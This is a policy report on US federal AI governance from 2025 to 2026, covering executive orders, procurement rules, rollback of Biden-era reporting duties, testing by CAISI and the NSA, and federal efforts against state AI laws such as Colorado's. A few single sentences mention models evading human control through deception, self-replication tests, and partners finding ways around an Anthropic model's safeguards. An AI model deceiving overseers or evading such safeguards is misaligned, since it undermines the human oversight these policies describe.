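# US federal policy on buying, deregulating and testing AI

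## Who makes federal AI policy, and with what legal instruments?

The US federal government buys artificial intelligence (AI) for its own use, writes and withdraws rules that affect the companies building it, and tests the most capable models for dangers to national security. Congress has passed no general law on how companies may develop AI. Since Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025, policy has therefore come mostly from the executive branch, through presidential orders, guidance from the White House budget office, the terms of purchase contracts, and voluntary commitments by companies. These instruments differ a good deal in whom they bind and how long they last, and several disputes over federal AI policy have been about whether the government was using the right instrument.

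### The instruments, from strongest to weakest

A statute is a law that Congress passes and the president signs, or that two thirds of each house pass over a veto. It can bind anyone, including the states, whose laws Congress can displace (preemption). Only another statute or a court that finds it unconstitutional can undo it. The main AI statute, the National AI Initiative Act of 2020, became law in January 2021 as part of a defense bill. It mostly organizes research, according to *Advancing America's AI Action Plan* (2026), a hearing briefing from the House Science, Space, and Technology Committee. The act puts the White House science office in charge of coordination and directed the government's standards institute to write a risk-management framework, which is voluntary for companies.

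The Act's definition of AI may be its most lasting contribution. Section 9401(3) of title 15 of the US Code defines AI as a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions affecting real or virtual environments, for objectives that humans have set. This covers both chatbots and spam filters. Trump's first AI order of 2025 used the same definition (Federal Register, 2025).

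A regulation is a rule that an agency writes under a power Congress has given it by statute, and it has the force of law over anyone the statute lets the agency regulate. The agency usually publishes a draft, takes public comments, responds to them and then issues a final text. To repeal a regulation, the agency must go through the process again and give reasons that will hold up in court.

The main regulation to know for AI is the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), which governs purchases by executive agencies. The Pentagon, the General Services Administration and NASA issue it jointly. It binds contracting officers, the officials who can sign contracts for the government, and applies to companies through the clauses those officers must put into contracts. Agencies add their own supplements. A separate procurement statute generally requires public comment before a significant change takes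 effect, except in urgent cases.

An executive order is quicker than legislation because the president can issue it without a vote, though it must stay within existing law. Ballotpedia's *Launching the Genesis Mission* describes executive orders as presidential directives that require executive-branch officials to take or stop some action. They bind agencies, not the public, so an AI company that sells nothing to the government often doesn't have to act on them. They are also easy to undo. Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110, on safe and trustworthy AI, on 30 October 2023. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) recounts that Trump rescinded it on 20 January 2025, through an order that revoked a batch of Biden's policies. The next president could rescind Trump's orders in the same way. A regulation or signed contract that grew out of an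 order stays in force until someone undoes it through its own procedure.

Executive orders are usually short on detail, so the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issues memoranda telling agencies how to carry them out. OMB does the same for statutes. A memorandum specifies things like which officials to appoint, which uses of AI need extra checks, and the deadlines. It needs no public comment, binds only agencies, and lasts until OMB replaces it. Two statutes on the government's own use of AI, from 2020 and 2022, require OMB to issue guidance, so a new administration can rewrite the memoranda but can't drop them without a replacement. OMB also reviews every agency's budget request, which gives agencies a reason to take its memoranda seriously.

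Amending the FAR can take years, but an agency can act sooner by issuing a class deviation. The agency's head, or a senior official acting for the head, authorizes contracting officers to depart from the regulation for a whole class of contracts. The deviation binds only that agency's staff, cannot override a statute, and lasts until the agency withdraws it or the FAR is amended to include the change. The administration has relied heavily on class deviations. When it began rewriting the entire FAR in 2025, agencies used them to adopt the new text part by part, before the formal rulemaking.

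A contract clause binds only the parties who sign and any subcontractors to whom the contract passes it down. Neither side can normally rewrite it alone. Unlike ordinary customers, however, the government can end most of its contracts whenever it decides that doing so serves its interest, provided it settles the contractor's costs. A company can protect itself by refusing to sign, but that protection is weaker than it sounds when the customer is the Pentagon. The best-known dispute of 2026, between the Pentagon and the AI developer Anthropic, grew out of a refusal to accept one term, "all lawful uses", which lets the government use a model for any legal purpose, whatever the developer's own usage policy says.

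Voluntary agreements are the weakest of these instruments. Any agency can make one with any willing company, and either can usually walk away. On 29 September 2026, leaders of six technology companies, including Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, signed an accord at the White House. They promised internal monitoring controls, a team to verify them, an outside auditor and an independent board committee to oversee repairs (Edwards, 2026, *Trump Forms 'Super Intelligence Force'*). At the event, Vice President JD Vance praised working with AI companies over regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). A company that breaks a public promise may in principle face a charge of deceiving its customers. The main difference from a regulation is that no official can make a company sign.

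Ranking the instruments by legal force can mislead readers about their practical effect. For example, the large language models (LLMs) that federal agencies buy must be truthful and ideologically neutral. (An LLM is a system trained on large amounts of text that produces text in response to instructions.) Trump set this requirement by executive order in July 2025, and OMB turned it into instructions for agencies that December, but neither document bound developers. A developer comes under the rule only when it signs a contract containing it. Contracts rank near the bottom by legal force, but this obligation is as enforceable as any other contract term.

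### The agencies

OMB and the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) are both part of the Executive Office of the President. OMB writes the instructions that agencies must follow, while OSTP coordinates and drafts strategy. OSTP's director, Michael Kratsios, led the writing of the AI Action Plan of July 2025, which drew on more than 10,000 public comments. The plan is a list of recommended actions, which have legal effect only once an agency or the president carries them out through a separate legal instrument.

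The General Services Administration (GSA), the government's central purchasing office, negotiates contracts that other agencies can buy from. A clause GSA writes into those contracts can therefore apply across the civilian government without any change to the FAR.

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Department of Commerce, writes voluntary standards and guidance. It houses the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests American and foreign models. The Biden administration founded CAISI in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed and restructured it in June 2025. According to the House Science, Space, and Technology Committee, Lutnick instructed CAISI to serve as industry's main point of contact for AI testing, conduct unclassified evaluations of cyber, biological and chemical risks, and reach voluntary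 agreements with companies. The committee's list of instructions includes no licensing power, and a developer can withhold a model from CAISI unless another arrangement gives the developer a reason to cooperate.

The Department of War, as the administration has called the Department of Defense since September 2025, is a very large customer and the parent department of the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's most sensitive networks. Under Executive Order 14409, of June 2026, the NSA decides which new models are "covered frontier models", meaning that their cyber capabilities pass a classified threshold. It develops the test with the Treasury and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). The arrangement is voluntary for developers, though heise online's *Trump grants exclusive access to new AI before anyone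 else* calls it "voluntold". The Congressional Research Service describes it as voluntary oversight that stops short of formal licensing or preclearance.

CISA, part of the Department of Homeland Security, defends civilian federal networks and can issue Binding Operational Directives, which civilian agencies must obey. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), Executive Order 14409, gave CISA thirty days to release directives speeding up the defense of those networks. The Treasury normally deals with the financial system, an obvious target for AI-assisted attacks.

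The Department of Justice represents the government in court, including in lawsuits over AI procurement and state AI laws. The June 2026 order also instructs it to give priority to AI-assisted identity fraud, computer fraud and wire fraud. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces the general ban on unfair or deceptive business practices, which covers AI companies. In a December 2025 executive order, Trump directed the FTC to draft a policy statement on how state laws requiring changes to truthful AI outputs might count as unfair and deceptive, according to *Executive Order Outlines Concepts of Plan for AI Regulation* by EPIC, a privacy group that opposes the order.

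Nobody was formally in charge of federal AI policy until the autumn of 2026, and it is not certain that anybody is now. On 4 October Trump announced on social media a "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate federal efforts and to deal with companies, consumer and religious groups, and operators of critical infrastructure. Edwards names four leaders, who report to the president and the White House chief of staff: Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton, FTC Chairman Andrew Ferguson, the Pentagon's technology chief Emil Michael, and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) lists Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as members too. The four leaders include neither Kratsios, whose OSTP wrote the strategy, nor anyone from Commerce, which has the testing office. Ferguson's role is also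 odd, because the FTC polices the same companies whose lead over foreign rivals the new body is meant to protect. A coordinating body would normally have to act through its members' own agencies and their existing powers.

### The main documents, January 2025 to December 2026

| Date | Document | Content |
|---|---|---|
| 20 Jan 2025 | Executive Order 14148 | Revokes Biden's AI order |
| 23 Jan 2025 | Executive Order 14179 | Starts a review of Biden-era AI policy; orders an action plan |
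| 3 Apr 2025 | OMB memoranda M-25-21 and M-25-22 | Rules for agencies' use and purchase of AI |
| June 2025 | Commerce Department statement | Turns the AI Safety Institute into CAISI |
| 23 July 2025 | AI Action Plan | Recommendations on innovation, infrastructure and diplomacy |
| 23 July 2025 | Executive Order 14319, "Preventing Woke AI" | Truth-seeking and neutrality as conditions for LLM purchases |
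| 23 July 2025 | Two further executive orders | Faster permits for data centers; support for AI exports |
| 24 Nov 2025 | Executive order on the Genesis Mission | A federal program for AI in science |
| 11 Dec 2025 | Executive Order 14365 | Measures against state AI laws |
| 11 Dec 2025 | OMB memorandum M-26-04 | Instructions for applying the "woke AI" order |
| Jan 2026 | Department of War AI strategy | Seeks "all lawful uses" terms in AI contracts |
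| Mar 2026 | Supply-chain risk designation of Anthropic | Pentagon finding that the company endangers national security systems |
| Mar 2026 | GSA draft contract clause | Proposed standard terms for AI purchases |
| Mar 2026 | White House legislative framework | Proposals to Congress, including preemption of state laws |
| 2 June 2026 | Executive Order 14409 | Cyber defense; voluntary government access to frontier models |
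| 29 Sept 2026 | Executive Order 14434 | "Super intelligence" as the official name for AI |
| 29 Sept 2026 | White House accord | Voluntary safety controls and audits at six companies |
| 4 Oct 2026 | Super Intelligence Force announcement | A new coordinating body |

### "Super intelligence"

The new body takes its name from Executive Order 14434, *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence*, which Trump signed on 29 September 2026. Agencies must now write "super intelligence" or "SI" instead of "artificial intelligence" or "AI". This applies to letters, public statements, websites, reports, policy documents and other non-statutory material, "to the maximum extent permitted by law". Trump had tried out the name at the United Nations a week earlier, arguing that "artificial" made the technology sound fake. *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported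 that in a later poll of his social media followers, 65% of more than 50,000 votes favoured "super" over "superior".

The order changes very little legally. A president cannot amend a statute by executive order, and nothing in this order is meant to. Existing statutes, regulations, contracts and grants keep their wording unless someone amends them separately. The law firm Wiley (2026), in *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”*, explains that the order's definition of super intelligence (SI) includes the 2020 Act's definition of AI. A spam filter therefore counts as SI too. Both terms will appear in new documents. Wiley expects "SI" in solicitations and procurement guidance, and NIST has already said that it is updating its communications. Dickey, in *AI by any other name?*, advises companies to prepare for two terms that may refer to the same systems in some settings and not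 in others. A contractor could easily receive a request for "SI services" that contains a clause about "AI", which would be merely untidy as long as the definitions match.

They might not always match, because the order gave Kratsios sixty days to submit draft legislation with a federal definition of SI, including possible changes to the statutory definition of AI. The deadline was 28 November 2026, and no published draft had appeared in news coverage by early December. Kratsios was required only to submit the draft, so one may be circulating inside the government. The statute would not change until Congress passed the legislation.

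The new name was already a term of art, as Croxton (2026) pointed out in *'Super Intelligence'*. Researchers generally use "superintelligence" for a system, so far hypothetical, that far outperforms humans at nearly everything. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a bill before Congress from Sanders and Casar, would outlaw superintelligence, which it defines as systems that match or exceed human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. Meanwhile, the executive branch has ordered its staff to use the word for everything from chatbots to spam filters. This report keeps the word "AI", which is still the term in the statutes and in the contracts and regulations that predate the order.

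## Which federal AI rules were withdrawn, and what replaced them?

Trump revoked the Biden administration's main AI document, Executive Order 14110, on 20 January 2025. He called it an "attempt to paralyze this industry" in the White House's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), his December order on state AI laws, though it had required little of companies beyond reports to the government. The most burdensome AI rule the administration has set aside covers chip exports, and it had not been formally repealed as of mid-2026.

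### What Executive Order 14110 required

Biden's order, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), takes up 36 pages in the Federal Register and consists mostly of instructions to agencies. For example, he told NIST to write guidelines for testing models and the Department of Energy to build tools for spotting nuclear, chemical and biological dangers.

Section 4.2 was the main exception. It gave the Commerce Department 90 days to start requiring reports from any company developing, or intending to develop, a "dual-use foundation model". This meant a general-purpose model that had at least tens of billions of parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) and could do well at seriously dangerous tasks. Biden's examples were helping non-experts make weapons of mass destruction, automating cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception.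 A company had to report its current and planned training runs, who held the finished model's parameters, and how it protected both from theft or tampering. It also had to report the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to draw harmful behavior out of a model, and what it had done in response. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report their location and capacity.

Biden used computing power as a stand-in for a model's dangerous abilities, which nobody can measure before the model exists. Until Commerce set its own conditions, the duty applied to any model trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, or 10²³ if the training data was mainly biological sequences such as DNA. The duty also applied to clusters whose machines shared a data center, had network links faster than 100 gigabits per second, and could in theory perform 10²⁰ operations per second. At that speed,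 a cluster would reach the 10²⁶ threshold in about twelve days, though a month or so is more realistic because real training runs fall well short of the theoretical maximum. The biological threshold was a thousand times lower, so a startup training a model on DNA data could reach it with a far smaller cluster.

Until NIST finished its testing guidance, Section 4.2 required a company to share the results of any tests it had conducted on biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, influence operations and self-replication. The section did not, strictly speaking, require any tests, so a company that had run none had no results to share. It also did not set a safety standard or require a company to get approval before training or releasing a model.

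Biden relied on the Defense Production Act of 1950 to bind companies as well as agencies. The statute lets the president demand information from companies, including for studies of whether American industry can support national defense. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce office that handles export controls and defense-industry surveys, argued in the Federal Register (2024) that because makers of military aircraft, surveillance equipment and security software already use AI, the government needs to know who is building the best models, how reliable and secure they are, and what an enemy could do with them. This argument supports a count of companies and chips well, but it is weaker for tests of whether a model can copy itself, which BIS tied to defense through possible misuse by adversaries.

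BIS sent a mandatory survey on 26 January 2024 to the companies it had identified as developing such models. In September it proposed a regulation to make the reports quarterly, covering the past quarter and plans for the next six months. A company that fell below the thresholds would have had to keep filing until it had filed seven reports with no changes. BIS promised to keep the information confidential. It also narrowed the definition of a cluster by raising the minimum network speed to 300 gigabits per second, according to the law firm Akin's summary, *BIS Proposes Reporting Requirements for Large AI Models and Computing Clusters*. The regulation was still a proposal when Biden left office.

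Biden had also told Commerce to propose rules requiring American cloud companies to report foreign customers who trained large models on their machines. Those rules rested on a separate statute, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act.

### Revocation and Executive Order 14179

The revocation ended Biden's instruction to collect reports but did not change the Defense Production Act, so Trump or a later president could send out the same survey again without asking Congress. Trump left Biden's Executive Order 14141, on AI infrastructure, in force that day. According to notes in the U.S. Code, it lasted until Trump's data center order of July 2025.

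Trump signed Executive Order 14179, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), three days after the revocation. It takes up less than two pages in the Federal Register and puts no duties on companies. It replaces Biden's eight principles with one goal, to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". Trump gave White House advisers 180 days to write an action plan and told them to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order. Agencies then had to suspend, revise or rescind whatever conflicted with the new goal, as far as the law allowed. Where they couldn't do so at once, they had to grant every exemption available. OMB had 60 days to revise its two memoranda on agencies' own use and purchase of AI, and it issued replacements in April 2025.

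Some of the work done under Biden's order remained in effect after the order was withdrawn. Biden had asked for a framework under which companies that make synthetic DNA would screen customers' orders for dangerous sequences, with compliance as a condition of federal research funding. That framework still applied in August 2026, according to *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026), an audit by the Wilson Center, a Washington research institute.

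### The AI Action Plan

Kratsios, Secretary of State Marco Rubio and Trump's AI adviser David Sacks signed the White House's *America's AI Action Plan*, published on 23 July 2025. Its three pillars are innovation, infrastructure, and international diplomacy and security. GovCIO's *One Year Later*, a trade-press review, counts more than 90 actions in the plan, while the Wilson Center counts 103 recommendations.

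The plan recommends asking the public which federal rules hinder AI, and having OMB work with agencies to revise or repeal them. It also recommends that the government reconsider the FTC's earlier AI investigations and orders, and consider states' AI laws when awarding funds. The plan calls for NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from its risk-management framework, which is nonbinding guidance.

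Among other things, the plan recommends that agencies buy LLMs only from developers who keep them free of "top-down ideological bias", that GSA build a shared purchasing system, and that every federal employee whose work could benefit get access to frontier models. NIST and CAISI are to publish guidelines to help agencies do their own AI testing, and CAISI is to examine Chinese models for censorship and Chinese Communist Party talking points. According to the House Science, Space, and Technology Committee, CAISI is also to lead the testing of frontier models for national security risks, including chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. The plan therefore calls for fewer rules for companies but a good deal of government testing.

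As of 27 August 2026, the Wilson Center rated seven of the 103 recommendations complete, 54 partly implemented and nine in progress. It could not publicly verify the other 33. At least 59% were therefore complete or partly implemented. An agency could meet the standard for "complete" by publishing a document or opening a program, even if no one had benefited yet.

Some of the more tangible results are in procurement. In August 2025, GSA launched USAi, a free platform where agencies can try out AI models. The Pentagon opened its own platform, GenAI.mil, that December and reported more than 1.5 million users by June 2026, according to GovCIO. Although this is good evidence of access, it does little to show that purchasing has improved. The Wilson Center cites the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, which found that four agencies, including GSA itself, were not systematically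 collecting lessons from their AI purchases.

CAISI has published evaluations of two Chinese models, DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2, and a preliminary assessment, with its British counterpart, of the cyber abilities of a third, Kimi K3. The Wilson Center found no public record of how agencies use the results. The infrastructure pillar has produced site selections and applications for faster permits but no completed data center. Commerce had received 78 applications under the export program and had named no winners.

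### Rollback by the agencies

The administration has often described its deregulation as one campaign, but the individual acts differ a lot in legal effect.

| Measure | Legal kind | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting duty under Executive Order 14110 | Binding on companies | Trump revoked the order in January 2025 |
| Quarterly reporting rule | Proposal, never binding | Still unfinished at the revocation |
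| OMB's two 2024 memoranda | Guidance, binding on agencies only | OMB replaced them in April 2025 |
| AI Diffusion Rule on chip exports | Binding regulation | Commerce stopped enforcing it in May 2025 |
| FTC order against Rytr | Binding on one company | The FTC set it aside in December 2025 |
| Review of rules that hinder AI | Plan | OSTP took comments until October 2025 |

Of these rules, the AI Diffusion Rule matters most to businesses. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published it in January 2025, a week before Trump took office. It extended export licensing for advanced AI chips to the whole world and added controls on the parameters of some closed models. Companies were due to comply with most of it from 15 May, but on 13 May Commerce announced that it would not enforce the rule and would repeal and replace it later.

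That shortcut conflicted with the principle that an agency needs a formal process to undo a regulation. GAO concluded that the non-enforcement announcement, a press release, was itself a rule that Commerce had to submit to Congress. Replacing the regulation has also proved difficult. Commerce sent a draft to OMB in February 2026 and withdrew it on 13 March. The draft would have restricted AI chip exports to anywhere in the world without US approval, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Withdraws Draft Rule That Called for Global AI Chip Permits* (2026). Freifeld (2026) reported for Reuters that Commerce had just called Biden's version "burdensome, overreaching, and disastrous", but people familiar with the new draft thought it seemed quite burdensome too. BTW Media, a technology news site, reported in mid-2026 that formal repeal was still only planned. Older chip controls, including licensing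 rules from 2023, stayed in force throughout.

The FTC's reversal concerned Rytr, a small company whose AI writing tool could draft customer reviews. In 2024 the commission, then under a Democratic majority, accused Rytr of giving its users the means to deceive shoppers. Rytr settled and accepted a ban on selling any review-writing service. A year later, with Rytr's consent, the FTC vacated the settlement. Inside Privacy, a law firm's blog, calls this the FTC's first action to implement the AI Action Plan.

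The FTC's *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order* rests mostly on general rules about when a supplier is liable for a customer's deception, rather than on AI policy. A supplier can be liable if it provides deceptive marketing material, sells an inherently deceptive product, or has reason to know that the customer will use the product to deceive. The commissioners found that the 2024 complaint against Rytr met none of these tests. Rytr's tool had honest uses, and the complaint did not allege that anyone had published a false review. Their finding on the third test is the weakest, because the complaint did state that some users had generated hundreds or even thousands of reviews, and it is hard to think of many honest reasons for one person to need a thousand. The commissioners answered that the complaint never connected those numbers to anything Rytr knew.

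If the commissioners are right about the law, the settlement was defective regardless of the Action Plan. They also wrote that the plan "requires" the FTC to review old orders, although the plan lists this under recommended actions. The reversal frees one company but doesn't legalize deceptive AI products, and the commissioners said they stood by another AI case, against DoNotPay.

The broader review began on 26 September 2025 with the Office of Science and Technology Policy's *Notice of Request for Information; Regulatory Reform on Artificial Intelligence* (2025). OSTP asked for examples of five kinds of barrier: rules that assume a human is doing the work, laws that can't accommodate AI at all, unclear rules, rules aimed directly at AI, and organizational problems such as untrained staff. Its example of a rule aimed directly at AI was guidance that stops federal employees from using AI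 on their work computers. OSTP also wrote that society cannot realize AI's benefits "through complete de-regulation". The request itself did not repeal any rules, and the Wilson Center's account of the review mentions no federal regulation repealed as a result.

### The arguments, checked against the text

The administration argues that rules slow American companies down while China advances quickly, and that the cost of compliance protects large firms from smaller competitors. The Action Plan calls AI "far too important to smother in bureaucracy at this early stage". In comments to OSTP, the International Center for Law and Economics (2025) argued that legal review and documentation are fixed costs, which are a greater burden for companies with less revenue. It also argued that existing laws address most harms from AI.

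This argument is mostly wrong about Biden's reporting duty. Section 4.2 could not delay a release. Except for developers of biological models, the companies that had to report could afford a month on an enormous cluster, so a quarterly report was a trivial expense for them. The cost might have mattered more to a small biology company. The cloud provisions were aimed at foreign users, so dropping them did not help American developers compete with Chinese ones. The argument is stronger against the chip rule, which restricted what American companies could sell abroad.

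The administration has a better argument about where the order was heading. The Action Plan says the order "foreshadowed an onerous regulatory regime", and the order's text offers some support for that. Biden had asked for recommendations on regulating the training and release of models, including mandatory safety evaluations. He also directed officials to take steps toward making AI safety guidelines compulsory for critical infrastructure. A fixed computing threshold would also have covered more companies as chips became cheaper, unless Commerce raised it. It is impossible to know whether any of this would have become onerous, because Trump revoked the order first.

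Critics have focused on OSTP's review. EPIC urged the office to withdraw its request, arguing that it signals to Americans that their rights and safety are "secondary to business interests". A commentary in Tech Policy Press called for objective analysis in place of "predetermined deregulatory conclusions". These worries are also mainly about the future, but weakening the rules at stake would matter far more to the public than the loss of Biden's order. OSTP's examples included medical devices, patient privacy and vehicle safety, where existing regulations go beyond reporting duties and can keep a dangerous product off the market.

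The revocation ended a compulsory source of government information about training runs and test results. By the summer of 2026, the administration wanted much of that information back. The Congressional Research Service notes that some tasks in the June 2026 order on frontier models resemble tasks in Biden's order. Whitford and Dress (2026) wrote in *One year in, US security response tests AI Action Plan* that the White House's handling of security vulnerabilities had departed from the plan and was unsettling markets. In June 2026, according to the Wilson Center, the administration used a temporary export control to limit foreigners' access to an Anthropic model after the company's partners reported ways around its safeguards. Biden's reporting requirement had not let officials restrict who could use a model.

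## How is the federal government trying to limit state AI laws?

States enacted 145 AI-related laws in 2025, over 50% more than in 2024, according to a count by the tracking firm Multistate.ai, reported by S&P Global. The Trump administration wants a single, light national standard instead. Congress hasn't passed one, so Trump has targeted state laws with lawsuits, funding threats and assignments for federal regulators. The most visible result so far is in Colorado, where legislators replaced a broad AI law with a narrower one while the Justice Department and Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, were challenging the original law in court.

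### What can override a state law

Under the Constitution, valid federal law prevails over conflicting state law. An executive order can override state law only if it exercises a power the president has from the Constitution or Congress, and neither has given presidents the power to cancel state AI laws. A company that stopped complying with a state law because Trump had called it onerous would still face the state's fines.

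Congress can preempt state laws expressly, and courts also find preemption where a company can't obey both the state and the federal rule, or where the state rule obstructs what Congress was trying to do. A federal agency can preempt state laws through regulation, but only on subjects that Congress has put under its authority. A court can also strike down a state law that violates the Constitution itself, for example by restricting free speech. This isn't strictly preemption, but the effect on the regulated company is nearly the same.

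### The 99–1 vote

Republicans first tried to limit state AI laws through legislation. In May 2025, the House passed a budget bill containing a ten-year moratorium on enforcing those laws. A special procedure lets budget bills pass the Senate with a simple majority, but it excludes provisions without a real effect on the budget. Senate Commerce Committee chair Ted Cruz therefore rewrote the moratorium as a condition on funding from the Broadband Equity, Access and Deployment (BEAD) program, which pays states to extend internet access. In the Senate Commerce Committee's *New Cruz Budget Reconciliation Bill Same as the Old* (2025), the committee's senior Democrat, Maria Cantwell, objected that the new language still held $42 billion in broadband money "hostage".

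Members of both parties opposed the moratorium. EPIC counts 40 state attorneys general and hundreds of legislators among the opponents, although Colorado's Democratic governor, Jared Polis, supported it. On 1 July 2025, senators voted 99 to 1 to remove it from the bill. The margin makes the opposition look somewhat larger than it was, because a compromise had collapsed the day before and supporters, including Cruz, had little reason to vote for a measure that was going to fail. Republican leaders tried again that autumn with the annual defense bill and failed. Trump signed his executive order on 11 December.

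### The December 2025 order, task by task

In Executive Order 14365, Trump complains that fifty sets of state rules are hard to comply with, particularly for startups, that some states require "ideological bias" in models, and that some regulate conduct outside their borders. The only law he singles out is Colorado's ban on algorithmic discrimination, which he writes "may even force AI models to produce false results".

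**The litigation task force.** Trump's order gave the attorney general 30 days, until 10 January 2026, to create an AI Litigation Task Force solely to challenge state AI laws. Attorney General Pam Bondi set it up on 9 January. The order suggests arguing that state laws interfere with interstate commerce or conflict with existing federal regulations, but allows any other ground the attorney general finds convincing. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Issues Order Pledging to Withhold BEAD Funds From States* notes that a 19 November draft contained substantially the same provision. The task force is probably the strongest part of the order, because the Justice Department already knows how to sue states and needs no new power to do it.

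**The Commerce list.** The Commerce Department had 90 days, until 11 March 2026, to publish a list of "onerous" state laws and say which ones the task force should look at. At a minimum, Commerce must identify laws that make models alter truthful outputs, and laws that may force companies to disclose information in ways that violate the Constitution. Butzel Long's *Department Of Commerce Report On State Artificial Intelligence Laws Expected* (2026), published on 13 March, still called the list forthcoming. Being listed does not invalidate a law, but the broadband penalty and the deadline for the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) both depend on the list.

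Commerce also had until 11 March to issue a notice making states with listed laws ineligible for "non-deployment" funds from BEAD, the federal broadband program. These funds are for purposes other than building networks, and the administration had freed up a lot of them by approving cheaper construction plans. A state with a listed law would keep its construction grants and lose access to the non-deployment funds only "to the maximum extent allowed by Federal law".

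The qualification could matter a great deal because Congress decides what conditions to attach to federal grants, and the Supreme Court has required those conditions to be clear and related to the program's purpose. Commerce would have to find authority for an AI condition in a broadband statute passed in 2021, before ChatGPT was released. The Senate had also just refused to attach much the same condition to the same program. Courts give limited weight to bills that Congress didn't pass, but any state that sued would surely cite the vote.

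The order also tells other agencies to review their discretionary grants, but sets no deadline. They are to consider limiting these grants to states that have no conflicting AI law or that sign an agreement not to enforce any such law while the grant lasts. A state that signs would not have to repeal its law.

The **Federal Trade Commission** (FTC) had until 11 March to explain when its ban on deceptive business practices preempts state laws that require changes to AI models' truthful outputs. The theory is that a company that obeys a state order to make its model less truthful deceives its customers, so federal law must override the order.

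This argument works only if a state law requires false outputs. Colorado's law covered decisions such as hiring and lending, where a model often produces a score or a recommendation. If a developer adjusts a hiring model so that it stops marking down applicants from certain postcodes, it is hard to identify any true statement that the change suppresses. A policy statement also only explains how the FTC interprets its statute, and judges can interpret it differently. The administration raised the issue again in July 2026 with a proposal that specifically mentioned Colorado's law, which the state had by then repealed (Sequeira, 2026, *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*).

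The chairman of the **Federal Communications Commission (FCC)** must open a proceeding within 90 days after Commerce publishes its list, so the deadline has no calendar date yet. The proceeding will consider whether to adopt a federal reporting and disclosure standard for AI models that would preempt conflicting state laws. The FCC regulates communications by wire, radio, satellite and cable, and it's not at all clear that training a language model is any of these. In 2019 a federal appeals court threw out the FCC's attempt to block state net neutrality rules across the board, reasoning that the agency could not preempt states in an area where it had disclaimed its own power to regulate. An AI disclosure rule would probably meet the same objection.

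Trump told his AI adviser and his science adviser to write a recommendation to Congress for a uniform framework that preempts conflicting state laws. He set no deadline, and the White House released its legislative framework in March 2026. The advisers could not propose preempting otherwise lawful state rules on child safety, on data centers and computing infrastructure (apart from general permitting reforms), or on a state's own purchase and use of AI. They could add further exceptions.

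These exceptions limit only what the advisers could recommend to Congress, though people often describe them as applying to the whole order. The order does not stop the task force from suing over a child safety law, or Commerce from listing one.

### xAI and the Justice Department against Colorado

Colorado passed its AI law, SB 24-205, in May 2024. It covered "high-risk" systems, which make or substantially influence decisions about things like jobs, loans, housing, education and health care. Developers and the businesses using their systems had to take reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination. Both also had to make disclosures, and the law called for risk-management programs and impact assessments. Each violation could cost $20,000. The law never took effect because legislators had postponed it to 30 June 2026.

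xAI sued Attorney General Phil Weiser on 9 April 2026. xAI's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) relies on four main constitutional arguments:

- *Free speech.* xAI treats the output of Grok, its language model, as its own speech. It argues that Colorado would force it to retrain Grok to reflect the state's views on race and diversity.
- *Interstate commerce.* The law applied wherever an AI system affected a Colorado resident, even if the developer, the user and the computers were all elsewhere. xAI is incorporated in Nevada, has its headquarters in California and has no Colorado office.
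- *Vagueness.* xAI objects that the law did not adequately define terms such as "historical discrimination" and left Weiser to fill the gaps.
- *Equal protection.* The definition of algorithmic discrimination exempted uses of AI meant to "increase diversity or redress historical discrimination". xAI calls this state-approved discrimination.

The commerce argument has become harder to win since 2023, when the Supreme Court upheld a California law on pork even though nearly all the affected farms were in other states. xAI also says in its complaint that it has customers in Colorado. The speech argument is less settled. It seems strongest for a chatbot answering questions about history and weakest for a score that a bank uses to refuse a mortgage, and the Colorado law was mostly about that kind of score.

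The Justice Department asked to join the case on 24 April, and Chief Judge Daniel Domenico agreed the same day. Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction* calls this the administration's first move in court to limit states' power over AI. The department argued equal protection, which was neither of the grounds Trump had named in his order. This was convenient because, as the docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser* shows, the Civil Rights Act of 1964 gives the government an unconditional right to join an equal protection case that the attorney general certifies as important.

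In *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*, Cooper, Weaver and colleagues divide the Justice Department's argument into two parts. The department argues that the act compels discrimination, because a company that must prevent unequal outcomes will monitor its results by race and sex and adjust its system to even them out. It also argues that the act permits discrimination through its diversity exemption. Justice Department official Brett Shumate said that laws like Colorado's "threaten national and economic security".

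The text of the law weakens the first half of the department's argument, because it defined algorithmic discrimination as *unlawful* differential treatment or impact. On a plain reading, companies only had to avoid what other laws already prohibited. The department replies that companies would have had to act on a mere risk, long before any court had found anything unlawful, and that cautious ones would overcorrect. Nobody can check that prediction against experience because the law never operated. The exemption looks more vulnerable. Proskauer quotes the government's claim that it "expressly authorizes intentional differential treatment". Colorado could answer that an exemption from its own statute doesn't excuse anyone from federal civil rights law, but it would still have to explain why it wrote race-conscious uses into the exemption.

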